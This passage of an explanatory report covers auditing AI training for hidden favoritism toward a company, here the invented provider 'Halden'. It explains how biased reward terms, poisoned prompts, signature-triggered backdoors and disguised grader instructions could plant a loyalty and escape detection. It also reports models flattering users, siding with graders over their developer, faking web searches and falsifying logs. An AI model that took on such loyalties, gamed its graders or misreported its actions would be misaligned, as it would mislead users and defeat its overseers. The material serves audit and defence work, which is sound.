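Scores show that a reward model favors Halden, but not what in the text it responds to. An auditor with the weights can look inside, and some designs make this much easier. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a sum over features that people can read. They first trained a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity in the middle layer of a Llama 3 model into features, using 50 million passages of web text. They then removed the later layers and trained the remaining ones, with one weight for each feature, on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is

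score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where zᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active and wᵢ is its weight. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. A feature described as calculations and programming had a positive weight, while one described as harmful actions and advice had a negative weight. The researchers then multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety questions and barely changed for everything else.

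This readability didn't reduce accuracy. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while GPT-4.1 scored 72.3 and the best conventional open model in the comparison scored 72.5.

An auditor could search the descriptions for Halden's name and check the weights, but this could miss favoritism because there may be no feature for a single company, and a description is only a summary. For example, the feature that GPT-4o described as "ethical considerations" also responded to a routine closing line that invites further questions. The training procedure could also hide favoritism. Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but continued to train the layers beneath it, so biased labels could in principle train those layers to activate a harmless-sounding feature, such as good security practice, whenever Halden's name appears. An auditor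 could not detect this from the feature's description or weight.

Running the name-swap test feature by feature would show which features produce the gap. Because the score is a sum, the difference between Halden's text and a control's is the sum of wᵢ × (zᵢ for Halden − zᵢ for the control). Suppose the excess gap is 0.20, and 0.16 of it comes from the security feature, which is more active when the text names Halden. The auditor then knows that the model raises Halden's score for security because of its name alone, and can look for the training labels that caused this. If the 0.20 comes from 500 features that each contribute a tiny amount, the method explains little.

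Few developers are likely to have built their reward model this way, but an auditor could build a readable one as a reference, using Liu and colleagues' SparseRM method. SparseRM is a small scoring head that takes 256 feature readings from a frozen language model. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 labeled examples, adjusting less than 1% as many parameters as conventional methods do, and it matched or beat most conventional reward models on truthfulness and safety. If an auditor trained such a head on trusted labels about Halden and its rivals, it might show which features an unbiased judge would rely on. Nobody has reported trying this with a named company.

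### What a clean result can miss

A high benchmark score doesn't rule out favoritism in a reward model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared the published scores of 24 models on the original RewardBench with their results on the social tests. The benchmark scores correlated strongly with accuracy on safety and moral questions (0.80), but hardly at all with the size of the gender bias in the pronoun test (−0.09). Benchmarks can also miss planted favoritism. In *Best-of-Venom*, the poisoned reward models agreed with held-out labels as often as the clean ones.

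A clean name-swap test is much better evidence, but only for conditions like those in the templates. Suppose the reward model favors Halden only when the user is a hospital purchasing manager, as in 1% of the templates. Even if Halden's excess gap is 2 in those cases, the average over all templates is only 0.02, and detecting that would take about 20,000 templates instead of 196. If the auditor thinks of hospital purchasers and tests them separately, a few templates are enough. It therefore helps to systematically vary users' occupations, countries and languages, along with the dates and tools mentioned in the prompt. This doesn't help if the trigger is a secret password, because even eight lowercase letters can form about 209 billion strings, too many to try.

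Name swaps also miss favors that work through a proxy, such as Halden's certification. The auditor can test for these by swapping what the answer recommends, so that one version recommends Halden's certification and the other an equivalent one.

Logged training episodes narrow the search considerably, because a bias in the reward model can change the policy only through the scores of answers the policy wrote to the developer's training prompts. If the developer kept those episodes, the auditor can take the ones that mention Halden, swap in a control's name, and rescore them. The test will then include any password hidden in those prompts, even if the auditor doesn't know it. Swapping names works less well when an answer contains facts about Halden that are false of the control, so someone has to remove or rewrite those passages first.

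There is a theoretical limit to what such testing can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who trains a classifier for a client can secretly keep the power to change its verdicts. The method works on any model. The attacker adds a component that changes the output if the input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody with limited computing power who can only submit inputs and read outputs will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

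The second result is about people who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network and otherwise trains it honestly. The proofs show that no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They cover only simple networks with one layer of random features, so they neither establish nor rule out that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a reward model made from a large language model.

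The first result carries over to reward models in principle, since a reward model is also a function from text to a number. But it assumes that the auditor can't see the weights. Someone who can inspect the model might notice a component that checks signatures, which has no ordinary reason to be there. The attacker would also need to plant signed text in the training prompts or demonstrations, because an ordinary policy would practically never write a valid signature by chance and so would learn nothing from the backdoor. The rescored episodes could expose this planted text.

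The theorem is therefore a weaker obstacle to finding broad favoritism than it first appears. A reward model that makes a chatbot recommend Halden to ordinary customers has to favor Halden in ordinary text, which a name-swap test samples. The theorem matters most for a loyalty that a secret phrase switches on, because no amount of scoring can establish that a model has no such loyalty. Goldwasser and colleagues point instead to a proof that the developer carried out the training as claimed. To guard against their second attack, the proof would have to cover the source of the random numbers as well as the data and the code.

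## Inspecting reward code and reinforcement-learning environments

Reward code can favor a principal even if every label, rubric and reward model is fair. Developers usually train on a weighted sum of several scores, and the code that computes this sum also applies penalties, exceptions and caps. Any of these can introduce a bias that name-swap tests on the reward model won't detect.

### A small term in a long sum

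The total for a chatbot's answer might look like this:

total = 1.0 × reward model + 0.5 × correctness − 0.2 × length penalty + 0.1 × extra term

Someone who wanted to favor Halden, the invented cloud provider, could add a term like the last one, which equals 1 when an answer recommends Halden and 0 otherwise. They could also change the weight of an existing term. If one score rewards answers that cite official documentation, and Halden publishes far more of it than its rivals, raising that score's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 helps Halden without any code that mentions it. They could add an exception, such as waiving the penalty for unsupported claims about "verified vendors," a list that contains only Halden. Or they could leave the sum unchanged and choose tasks in which answers score well by helping Halden.

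The extra term would barely change the average reward that developers watch during training. If 2% of prompts ask which cloud provider to choose, and every answer to them recommends Halden, the term raises the average by 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002. With 512 episodes per update and scores that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each update's average is about 0.044, or 22 times that increase. The average also rises during training as the policy improves.

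Grouping the scores by topic and principal makes the term easy to see. In this hypothetical log, half of the answers about cloud providers recommend Halden:

| Episodes | Share of all episodes | Average of the ordinary terms | Average of the extra term, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.610 | 0.001 |
| Choosing a cloud provider | 2% | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| Choosing a cloud provider, answer recommends Halden | 1% | 0.590 | 0.100 |
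| Choosing a cloud provider, answer recommends a rival | 1% | 0.590 | 0.000 |

If the developer logged only the totals, the auditor has to detect a gap of 0.1 among scores with a standard deviation of 1, which takes about 1,570 episodes of each kind. A large archive will contain that many, but the gap could also exist because the answers that recommended Halden were better.

The effect of a 0.1 gap depends on β. If a model initially recommends Halden 5% of the time, the gap raises that rate to about 12% at β = 0.1 and to 89% at β = 0.02.

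With some training algorithms, a reward term with a tiny weight can have a large effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, samples several answers to a prompt and updates the policy according to how many standard deviations each answer's score lies from the group's average. Suppose the ordinary terms give all 16 answers to a prompt the same score, as can happen with a pass/fail check that every answer passes, and an extra term rewards the only answer that recommends Halden. That answer lies nearly 4 standard deviations above the average whether the extra term's weight is 0.1 or 0.001, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a term because its weight looks negligible.

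### Reading the reward code

The auditor needs the reward code that ran in training and its configuration files, because developers often keep each reward term's weight there and may change it partway through a run. For each term, the auditor records its purpose, author, date added and weight at each stage of training. Rescoring logged episodes, as described earlier, shows whether the disclosed code produced the recorded scores.

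The names of principals that a reward might favor often sit outside the reward code. A harmless-looking line may load a list of trusted sources from another file, match the answer against a long search pattern, or send it to another program for a score. The auditor has to open each of these and search it for the candidate principals' aliases. Default values also need checking, because the reward code has to assign a score when an AI grader fails to return a readable one, and a generous default for one category of prompts works as a bonus.

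The auditor can then run the name-swap test on the complete reward code and compare the total as well as each term. If Halden's excess gap is 0.01 in the reward model and 0.11 in the total, the code adds the other 0.10. Switching off one term at a time shows which term adds it. As with rubric clauses, two terms can have the same effect, so the auditor should also switch them off in pairs.

### An experiment with a second score

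*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second score could plant a preference during training that also served an ordinary purpose. The paper comes from LASR Labs, a London research program on risks from advanced AI, and hasn't been peer reviewed. The assumed attacker is an insider, either an employee with access to the data and reward prompts or a misaligned AI model working as a grader.

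The runs' official purpose was to make Google's Gemma-3-12B answer more concisely. A short program scored each answer's length. An AI grader also scored each answer from −1 for hostility toward a chosen entity to +1 for enthusiastic praise, with 0 for answers that didn't mention it. The entity was the United Kingdom in some runs and turkeys (the birds) in others. A third score rewarded coherent writing.

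A praise score has no effect on prompts where the entity never comes up. The 500 training prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, of which 2.2% mention the UK and 0.1% mention turkeys. The researchers therefore changed the prompts as well as the reward sum, replacing some with prompts that invited the subject, such as a request for the best brand of British shortbread.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked the trained model for its favorite country or animal, and also had it choose between the entity and an alternative. The original model never named either entity as its favorite, and it chose the entity in about 20% of the comparisons. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trained model named the entity as its favorite more than 20% of the time or chose it in more than 40% of the comparisons.

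Reinforcement learning succeeded with 25% of the prompts altered, while supervised fine-tuning needed 75%. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from concise answers written by a model told to love the entity, after the researchers had removed every answer that mentioned the entity openly. Both methods raised the share of comparisons that each entity won to over 40%. But only turkeys under reinforcement learning and the UK under supervised fine-tuning became frequent favorites.

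The researchers then tried to filter out the altered prompts before training. One filter used GPT-5 mini to look for suspicious themes, another flagged words that occurred unusually often, and a third flagged prompts that differed in meaning from a clean reference set. The table shows the share of altered prompts each filter caught in the reinforcement-learning runs and, in brackets, the share of clean prompts it wrongly flagged.

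| Filter | Turkeys, 25% altered | UK, 25% altered | UK, 50% altered, using Alpaca's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of a tenth | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |
| Language model | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequency | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
| Meaning | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

The turkey prompts were the easiest to catch, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble them. The best filter caught about 14 of the 125 UK prompts that the researchers wrote themselves (11%).

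False alarms were rare on these data sets but not elsewhere. The researchers tuned the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean data, then ran it on a clean set of harmful requests of the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse. It flagged 77.6% of them. The filter based on meaning, tuned to the same target, flagged 13.6%. Prompts on an unusual subject look anomalous whether or not anyone planted them, so a filter needs recalibrating for each kind of training data.

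Removing the flagged prompts lowered the preference for the entity in nearly every reinforcement-learning run. In the UK runs, however, removing a random tenth of the prompts worked about as well. Random removal shouldn't help, because it leaves the share of altered prompts unchanged, so Draganov and colleagues couldn't rule out that the randomness of reinforcement learning had weakened those attacks. The filters did beat random removal for turkeys, but they didn't help against supervised fine-tuning.

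The attack would also have been conspicuous in practice. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the attack replaced a quarter of the training prompts, a large share. One of the two entities was an animal, which is very different from a company or a head of state. The filters screened only the training data. The grader's prompt included an instruction to judge answers solely on how much love they expressed for the entity, and anyone who read it would have found the attack. A careful insider would disguise the instruction, perhaps as a criterion that only one company meets, and the experiment didn't test how well a human reader would detect that.

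### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a new reward signal got past the company's tests. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Favoritism toward a principal would enter a model through the reward in the same way, though it is a different fault from flattery.

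The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than an honest one, while the vote signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the vote signal has a weight of 0.2, the total favors the honest answer by 0.1. Raising that weight to 0.6 makes the total favor the flattering answer by 0.1, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

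The same could happen with favoritism toward a principal. A policy may have learned to favor Halden from web text, and a fair reward model that scores balanced advice above sales pitches may be suppressing that tendency. If someone lowers that reward model's weight, the favoritism can return, even though the edit would not mention Halden. The auditor should therefore compute Halden's excess gap in the total reward before and after every change to the reward-model weights.

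OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back to the older version on Monday.

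OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its post doesn't report an experiment that removed only the vote signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain. It is clearer that the tests failed. Flattery is also one of the most visible habits training can produce, because every user encounters it. A slight preference for one supplier in 2% of conversations would probably have lasted much longer, and users might have rated the confident recommendations highly.

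### Errors that developers found late

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a reward error that took months to trace. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time. The words became even more common after GPT-5.4, and an internal analysis found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

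OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement-learning answers that contained one of the two words with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with the creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the data sets in the audit.

An auditor could repeat this procedure almost unchanged with "Halden" in place of "goblin". The auditor would first check whether mentions of Halden cluster in one product, language or group of users, then take pairs of logged answers to the same task, one favorable to Halden and one not, and compare them on each reward signal separately. This comparison needs no invented templates, because the policy wrote all the texts, but it does need logs that record each signal separately.

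The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward applied only when that prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks the behavior transferred and that later training reinforced it by reusing the model's own answers as demonstrations. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as other creatures. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the habit even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Similarly, a bonus for Halden that applied only to business customers could affect answers to everyone else, and the effect could survive in the next model after someone deleted the code. The auditor should therefore also ask for the reward code of earlier models whose answers went into the current one's training data.

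Other errors involved the input to the scoring programs. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If the reward depends on it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of why the model acted. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed chains of thought in far fewer episodes of Opus 4.6's training.

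This error had nothing to do with favoritism, but it shows that a developer's description of its scoring can be unintentionally wrong for months. An auditor should compare what each scoring program was supposed to receive with what it received. This comparison would also reveal a grader that received the user's employer or country when it should have received only the answer. If an error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode.

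Another late discovery seems to have involved tool use, though the account is secondhand. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes a passage attributed to OpenAI about a bug in GPT-5.1's training that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. According to the passage, the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this made up most of its deceptive behavior after release. Rewards for calling a tool also deserve a close look in a favoritism audit, because a company may own the tool. If the code rewards each query to one company's search service, the policy will learn to send that company more business.

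### When the policy learns what its grader rewards

Biased rewards could affect more of a policy's behavior if training also teaches the policy to work out what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say graders reward, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

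The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did, even against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed near zero. To test honesty, the researchers gave one copy documents saying that graders reward finishing a task at any cost, and gave the other documents saying that graders reward admitting failure. Which documents a copy had read affected its willingness to break a promise or falsify a log far more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

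To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership is a rough stand-in for a model that favors one principal, although the tests concerned only coding style.

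A policy like the late o3 checkpoint might learn from a few biased environments that its graders favor Halden, and then favor Halden in tasks where no biased term applies. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this. If it happens, an auditor can't estimate the harm by counting the tasks where a biased term applied. The wording of environments would also matter, because the policy can learn whose approval to seek from a prompt or file that identifies the grader's employer.

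### Going through the environments

An RL environment might have the policy act as a purchasing assistant that reads quotes from three cloud providers and places an order. The scoring program would give 1 if the order matches an answer key and 0 otherwise.

The auditor starts with the scoring program and the hidden tests, which the policy can't see while it works. In a coding task, a hidden test might pass only when the program stores its files through Halden's software, even though the instructions allow any provider. The policy would learn to use Halden's software because its programs fail the test otherwise, and a search of the prompts for Halden's name would find nothing.

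For the purchasing tasks, the auditor works out the right order from the criteria in each prompt and compares it with the answer key. If the key departs from those criteria mostly in Halden's favor, it is biased. But the tasks can be slanted even if the key is correct in every one. Halden might have the best quote in 210 of the 300 tasks that include it, while each control provider has the best quote in about a third of its tasks. The policy would then learn from accurate scores that Halden is usually the right choice.

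Next, the auditor lists who gains and who loses when the policy succeeds at each task. A language model can do the first pass, with a person checking a sample and every task that involves a candidate. The results for a hypothetical collection of environments might look like this:

| | Tasks in which the policy works for it | Tasks in which the policy works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Halden | 62 | 0 |
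| Average of the five controls | 20 | 17 |

Working against a company could mean breaking into a copy of its software, writing a critical review of it or negotiating down its price. Finding zero such tasks for Halden would be extremely unlikely if the developer had treated it like the controls. There may be an innocent reason, such as license terms that forbid security tests of Halden's products, and the auditor should ask to see the license. Even if the reason is innocent, a policy trained on this collection would have practiced finding flaws only in Halden's rivals.

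The auditor then replaces the principal, Halden, with a control everywhere it appears, in the prompt, files, tool outputs, hidden tests and logged record of what the policy did, and reruns the scoring program on that record. The swap should also cover the person giving the orders. An environment might penalize the policy for opening a colleague's private files except when the request comes from a Halden address, and swapping only supplier names wouldn't reveal that.

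Swapping names breaks some environments for reasons unrelated to favoritism, for example because a file path or web address contains the old name. Swapping one control for another measures how often this happens. If replacing Halden changes the score in 31 of 500 tasks, and replacing one control with another changes it in 6, breakage explains only a small part of the 31 changes. The direction of the changes also matters. If 27 of the 31 scores fell when Halden's name was removed and 4 rose, McNemar's test statistic is 23² / 31, or about 17, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The auditor can then read the 27 scoring programs one by one.

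### Bought tasks and the task mix

A developer that buys environments from a vendor may know little about who wrote them. The auditor should ask for the contract and the names of the vendor's owners, its other large customers, and the person at the developer who accepted each delivery. If Halden owns a stake in the vendor, the auditor should inspect that vendor's tasks first. A quick test is to compare them with the developer's own tasks on the same subject. An advantage for Halden that appears in only one vendor's tasks suggests that the vendor is the source.

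Bias in purchased tasks can be hard to detect if the vendor delivers the scoring program only in compiled form, because the auditor can't read it and has to ask for the source code or rely on swaps. Bias can also go unnoticed if the program fetches files from the vendor's servers while it runs, because the program can then change after the developer has approved it. The auditor should look for such connections and check whether the developer kept a copy of what the program downloaded. A vendor may also sell the same tasks to several developers, in which case finding the same bias in two companies' models wouldn't show that it arose independently.

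The mix of tasks in a run can be slanted even if every environment is fair. The plan for a run usually sets how often the policy will see each kind of task, and the logs show how often it did. If tasks with Halden as the client were planned as 0.5% of episodes but made up 2%, the policy saw 204,800 of them in an archive of 10.24 million episodes instead of 51,200, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

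Halden's share of the training tasks can grow without anyone intending it. Some training programs drop tasks that the policy always solves or always fails, and some discard episodes that crash. If tasks about Halden's rivals crash more often, Halden's share grows. The auditor can check for this by comparing Halden's tasks with control tasks of similar difficulty and crash rate. If the control tasks kept their planned share, the auditor should find out who edited the settings that decide which tasks the policy sees.

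Even a small share of the training mix can affect a model's behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks for deception, honesty, flattery, reward hacking and health. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. The experiment rewarded good traits, and it is an open question whether the effects of a small share of tasks that reward loyalty to one company would spread as easily. The results do suggest that an auditor shouldn't skip a group of tasks just because it makes up only 0.5% of the mix.

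### What developers disclose in 2026

OpenAI has described individual reward signals mainly when something went wrong. Its posts on sycophancy and goblins identify the signal involved and explain how it affected the model, but neither gives the signal's weight or the size of the other reward terms. In the sycophancy post, OpenAI also admits that its release notes for the GPT-4o update didn't say enough about what had changed.

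In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend having AI agents and people review training data sets, adjusting graders to penalize models that exploit their environment, keeping the chain of thought away from automated graders, and storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. These measures target cheating and escape, but two could also help a favoritism audit. The storage would help directly if developers also kept the scores and reward code there. The data review would help only if reviewers also asked who benefits from each task.

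OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes, training without live internet access, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A sandbox limits what the policy can reach but does not fix a biased scoring program inside it.

Anthropic disclosed its exposure of chains of thought in its risk update on Claude Mythos and in the system card for Opus 4.6, a report that accompanies the model's release. Højmark and colleagues cite two later Anthropic system cards. According to the Opus 4.8 card, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the Fable 5 card, the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward. An auditor can learn something from these findings about how the policy responds to being scored, but not what the scores reward.

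Outside assessors now see more than the public does. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes give Apollo Research access to "training intervention records", which could be very useful to a favoritism audit if they cover changes to reward terms and weights during a run. METR can sample training episodes and checkpoints from the run it is assessing. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so an engineer's remark about an odd line in the reward code might never reach the public report. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

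By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research were publicly disagreeing about Apollo's access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that assessors had the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff. He added that Apollo could ask for more. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

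## Confirming the effect in the trained model and judging whether it was deliberate

A biased reward doesn't always produce a biased model. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may have been high, the run may have stopped early, another reward term may have offset the bias, or the policy may never have written the answers that the bias would have rewarded. A model can also favor a principal for reasons unrelated to its rewards, such as a preference learned from web text or a line in its system prompt. An auditor who finds a problem in the labels, rubrics, reward model or code still has to show that the trained model favors the principal and that the problem caused it. Showing that somebody intended this requires different evidence.

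### Before and after the suspect stage

The most direct test uses two checkpoints, one from just before the suspect stage of training and one from just after. The auditor gives both checkpoints the same prompts about Halden and its control providers, without a system prompt, and counts the endorsements. A program first replaces every provider's name in the answers with a neutral placeholder, so that a judge's own opinion of Halden can't affect the count. Suppose the results look like this, with 1,000 different prompts for each provider:

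| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 20% | 41% | +21 points |
| Average of the five controls | 19% | 23% | +4 points |

The training stage made the model more likely to endorse providers in general, but the increase for Halden was 17 points larger than for the controls. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 13 to 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

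The auditor can also check whether the reward model's bias is large enough to explain the change. The odds of an endorsement rose by a factor of 2.8 for Halden and 1.3 for the controls, so Halden's rose about 2.2 times as much. If the reward model gave Halden an excess gap of 0.1 and the developer used β = 0.1, the formula for how training amplifies a gap predicts a factor of 2.7 at the optimum. Real runs usually stop short of the optimum, so a bias of this size is enough to explain the observed 2.2. If the excess gap were only 0.01, the formula would predict 1.1, and the auditor should look for another cause, such as an unlisted term in the reward code.

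Testing extra checkpoints helps show when the favoritism began. If someone edited the reward at update 12,000 and Halden's advantage was flat until then, the edit is a much more likely cause than if the advantage had been growing since update 2,000. The auditor should also test the released model, because later training can weaken or strengthen what the model learned earlier.

Favoritism can depend on who is asking as well as on the subject. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on models that pursue hidden goals, notes that a loyal model might overrate its principal, or might work harder and drop its usual limits when it believes the principal set the task. Requests for advice about Halden would mostly reveal the inflated opinion. To test for extra effort and dropped limits, the auditor can give the model identical tasks signed by an employee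 of Halden and by an employee of a control organization, then compare the quality of the work and the number of refusals.

Comparing checkpoints can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Xiao and Aranguri gave the OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after DPO the same randomly chosen prompts from real users. They compared the changed answers with the training pairs using the model's internal activity, as in their ranking of suspect pairs, and grouped those whose activity pointed in a similar direction. The groups showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, to reply at length to short greetings, and to comply with some harmful requests.

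The model rarely complied with the harmful requests unless they included a harmless formatting instruction, so a test that used only the plain requests would have found almost nothing. Favoritism toward Halden could also depend on a small detail of the prompt, so it makes sense to test with real users' prompts as well as templates. But a random sample of a few hundred prompts would include only a handful about a subject that makes up 1% of conversations, so the auditor should draw extra prompts on subjects where the candidate principals have something to gain.

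### Retraining without the suspect data

A checkpoint comparison identifies the stage that changed the model, but thousands of things may have happened in that stage. To find out which of them mattered, the auditor can repeat the stage on a smaller model, leaving out the suspect data. This hypothetical experiment concerns 1,000 suspect pairs about Halden, and the auditor runs each version three times:

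| Training data | Halden's advantage over its controls, in points |
|---|---|
| All the pairs | 16, 14, 17 |
| Without the 1,000 pairs about Halden | 2, −1, 3 |
| Without 1,000 random pairs on other subjects | 15, 17, 14 |
| All the pairs, with fresh blind labels on those about Halden | 3, 1, 2 |

The pairs about Halden caused the advantage, since removing them nearly eliminates it and removing the same number of other pairs doesn't. The last row suggests that the labels on those pairs were responsible. If the advantage had stayed near 15 points with fresh labels, the likelier explanation would be that the better answers happened to favor Halden, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where every label was accurate.

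The random removal is important, though easy to skip. In Draganov and colleagues' runs that favored the United Kingdom, deleting a random tenth of the prompts weakened the attack about as much as deleting the ones a filter flagged. The repeated runs also matter, because reinforcement learning can give quite different results from the same data.

If the auditor suspects a reward term or an environment, they rerun the reinforcement learning without it and again compare the result with a run that leaves out a component they don't suspect.

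A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a large one. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the same poisoned data varied enormously between models, and model size didn't predict resistance. The data may therefore have affected the large model even if the small one shows no favoritism. Favoritism in the small model shows that the data can produce the effect, and the checkpoint comparison then suggests that it did. Repeating the suspect training stage on the large model, starting from its saved checkpoint, gives the best evidence, but few developers will pay for that unless the smaller experiment has already found favoritism.

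### A planted loyalty that audits missed

An auditor without training records can only question the finished model. Lamerton and Roger measured how well that works when the model is loyal to someone. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views toward harmful acts that would help one politician. The activation rate of about 70% mentioned earlier held at every size. The models showed this behavior in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1 of 100 when the conversation concerned a different politician.

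The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At the first, they knew only that a model can have hidden objectives. At the second, they knew that it might have a secret loyalty. At the third, they also knew the condition that activates the loyalty. At the fourth, they knew the principal's name instead of the condition, and at the fifth they knew both. They used five fixed techniques, including asking the model outright, writing the first words of its answer for it, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level.

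Without the name, these techniques caught nothing in 1,800 answers from the four main models (the three sizes and a version trained without counterexamples). With the name, the detection rate averaged about 5% across techniques and models. The best single result was 17%, which was only 5 of 30 answers.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model plays the user over many turns. When given both the name and the condition, Petri drew out the loyalty in 8 to 10 of 20 conversations with each of the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations before any loyalty training, because some models go along with extreme requests from anyone. An auditor who didn't test the model before loyalty training would have mistaken this general compliance for loyalty.

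Swapping in other politicians gave a clearer result. With the fixed techniques and full knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for its real principal and 4–8% of the time for four alternatives. This name-swap test worked on a finished model even though the loyalty was hard to draw out.

These results concern a loyalty planted by supervised fine-tuning on written conversations. Nobody has shown that reward-based training would produce a loyalty equally hard to detect, so applying the results to biased labels or reward code is an inference. It's a reasonable inference because the auditor questions the finished model the same way in either case, but a preference learned from rewards may well be broader and easier to notice than one built to activate only for a certain kind of user.

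The training data gave the loyalty away more readily than the model did. For each of three data sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they looked. The table shows how many of those with the top rating were planted, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

| Share of the data that was planted | Rated most concerning | Planted, among those | Precision | Interval |
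|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 29–96% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15–95% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1–91% |

These counts are too small for the percentages to be a good guide to how the monitor would do on another sample. But the monitor raised two false alarms in each sample, which suggests that precision fell because there were fewer planted conversations to find. If the samples contained the expected number of planted conversations, about 22 in total, the monitor gave 9 of them (about 40%) the top rating. At the same rates, a data set of 100,000 conversations with 100 planted ones would yield about 40 true alarms and 2,200 false ones. A small team could read these in a few weeks, so the method might still be useful when the planted share is tiny. As the first section explained, though, it relied on harm that was visible in the text.

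### The cost of trying every candidate

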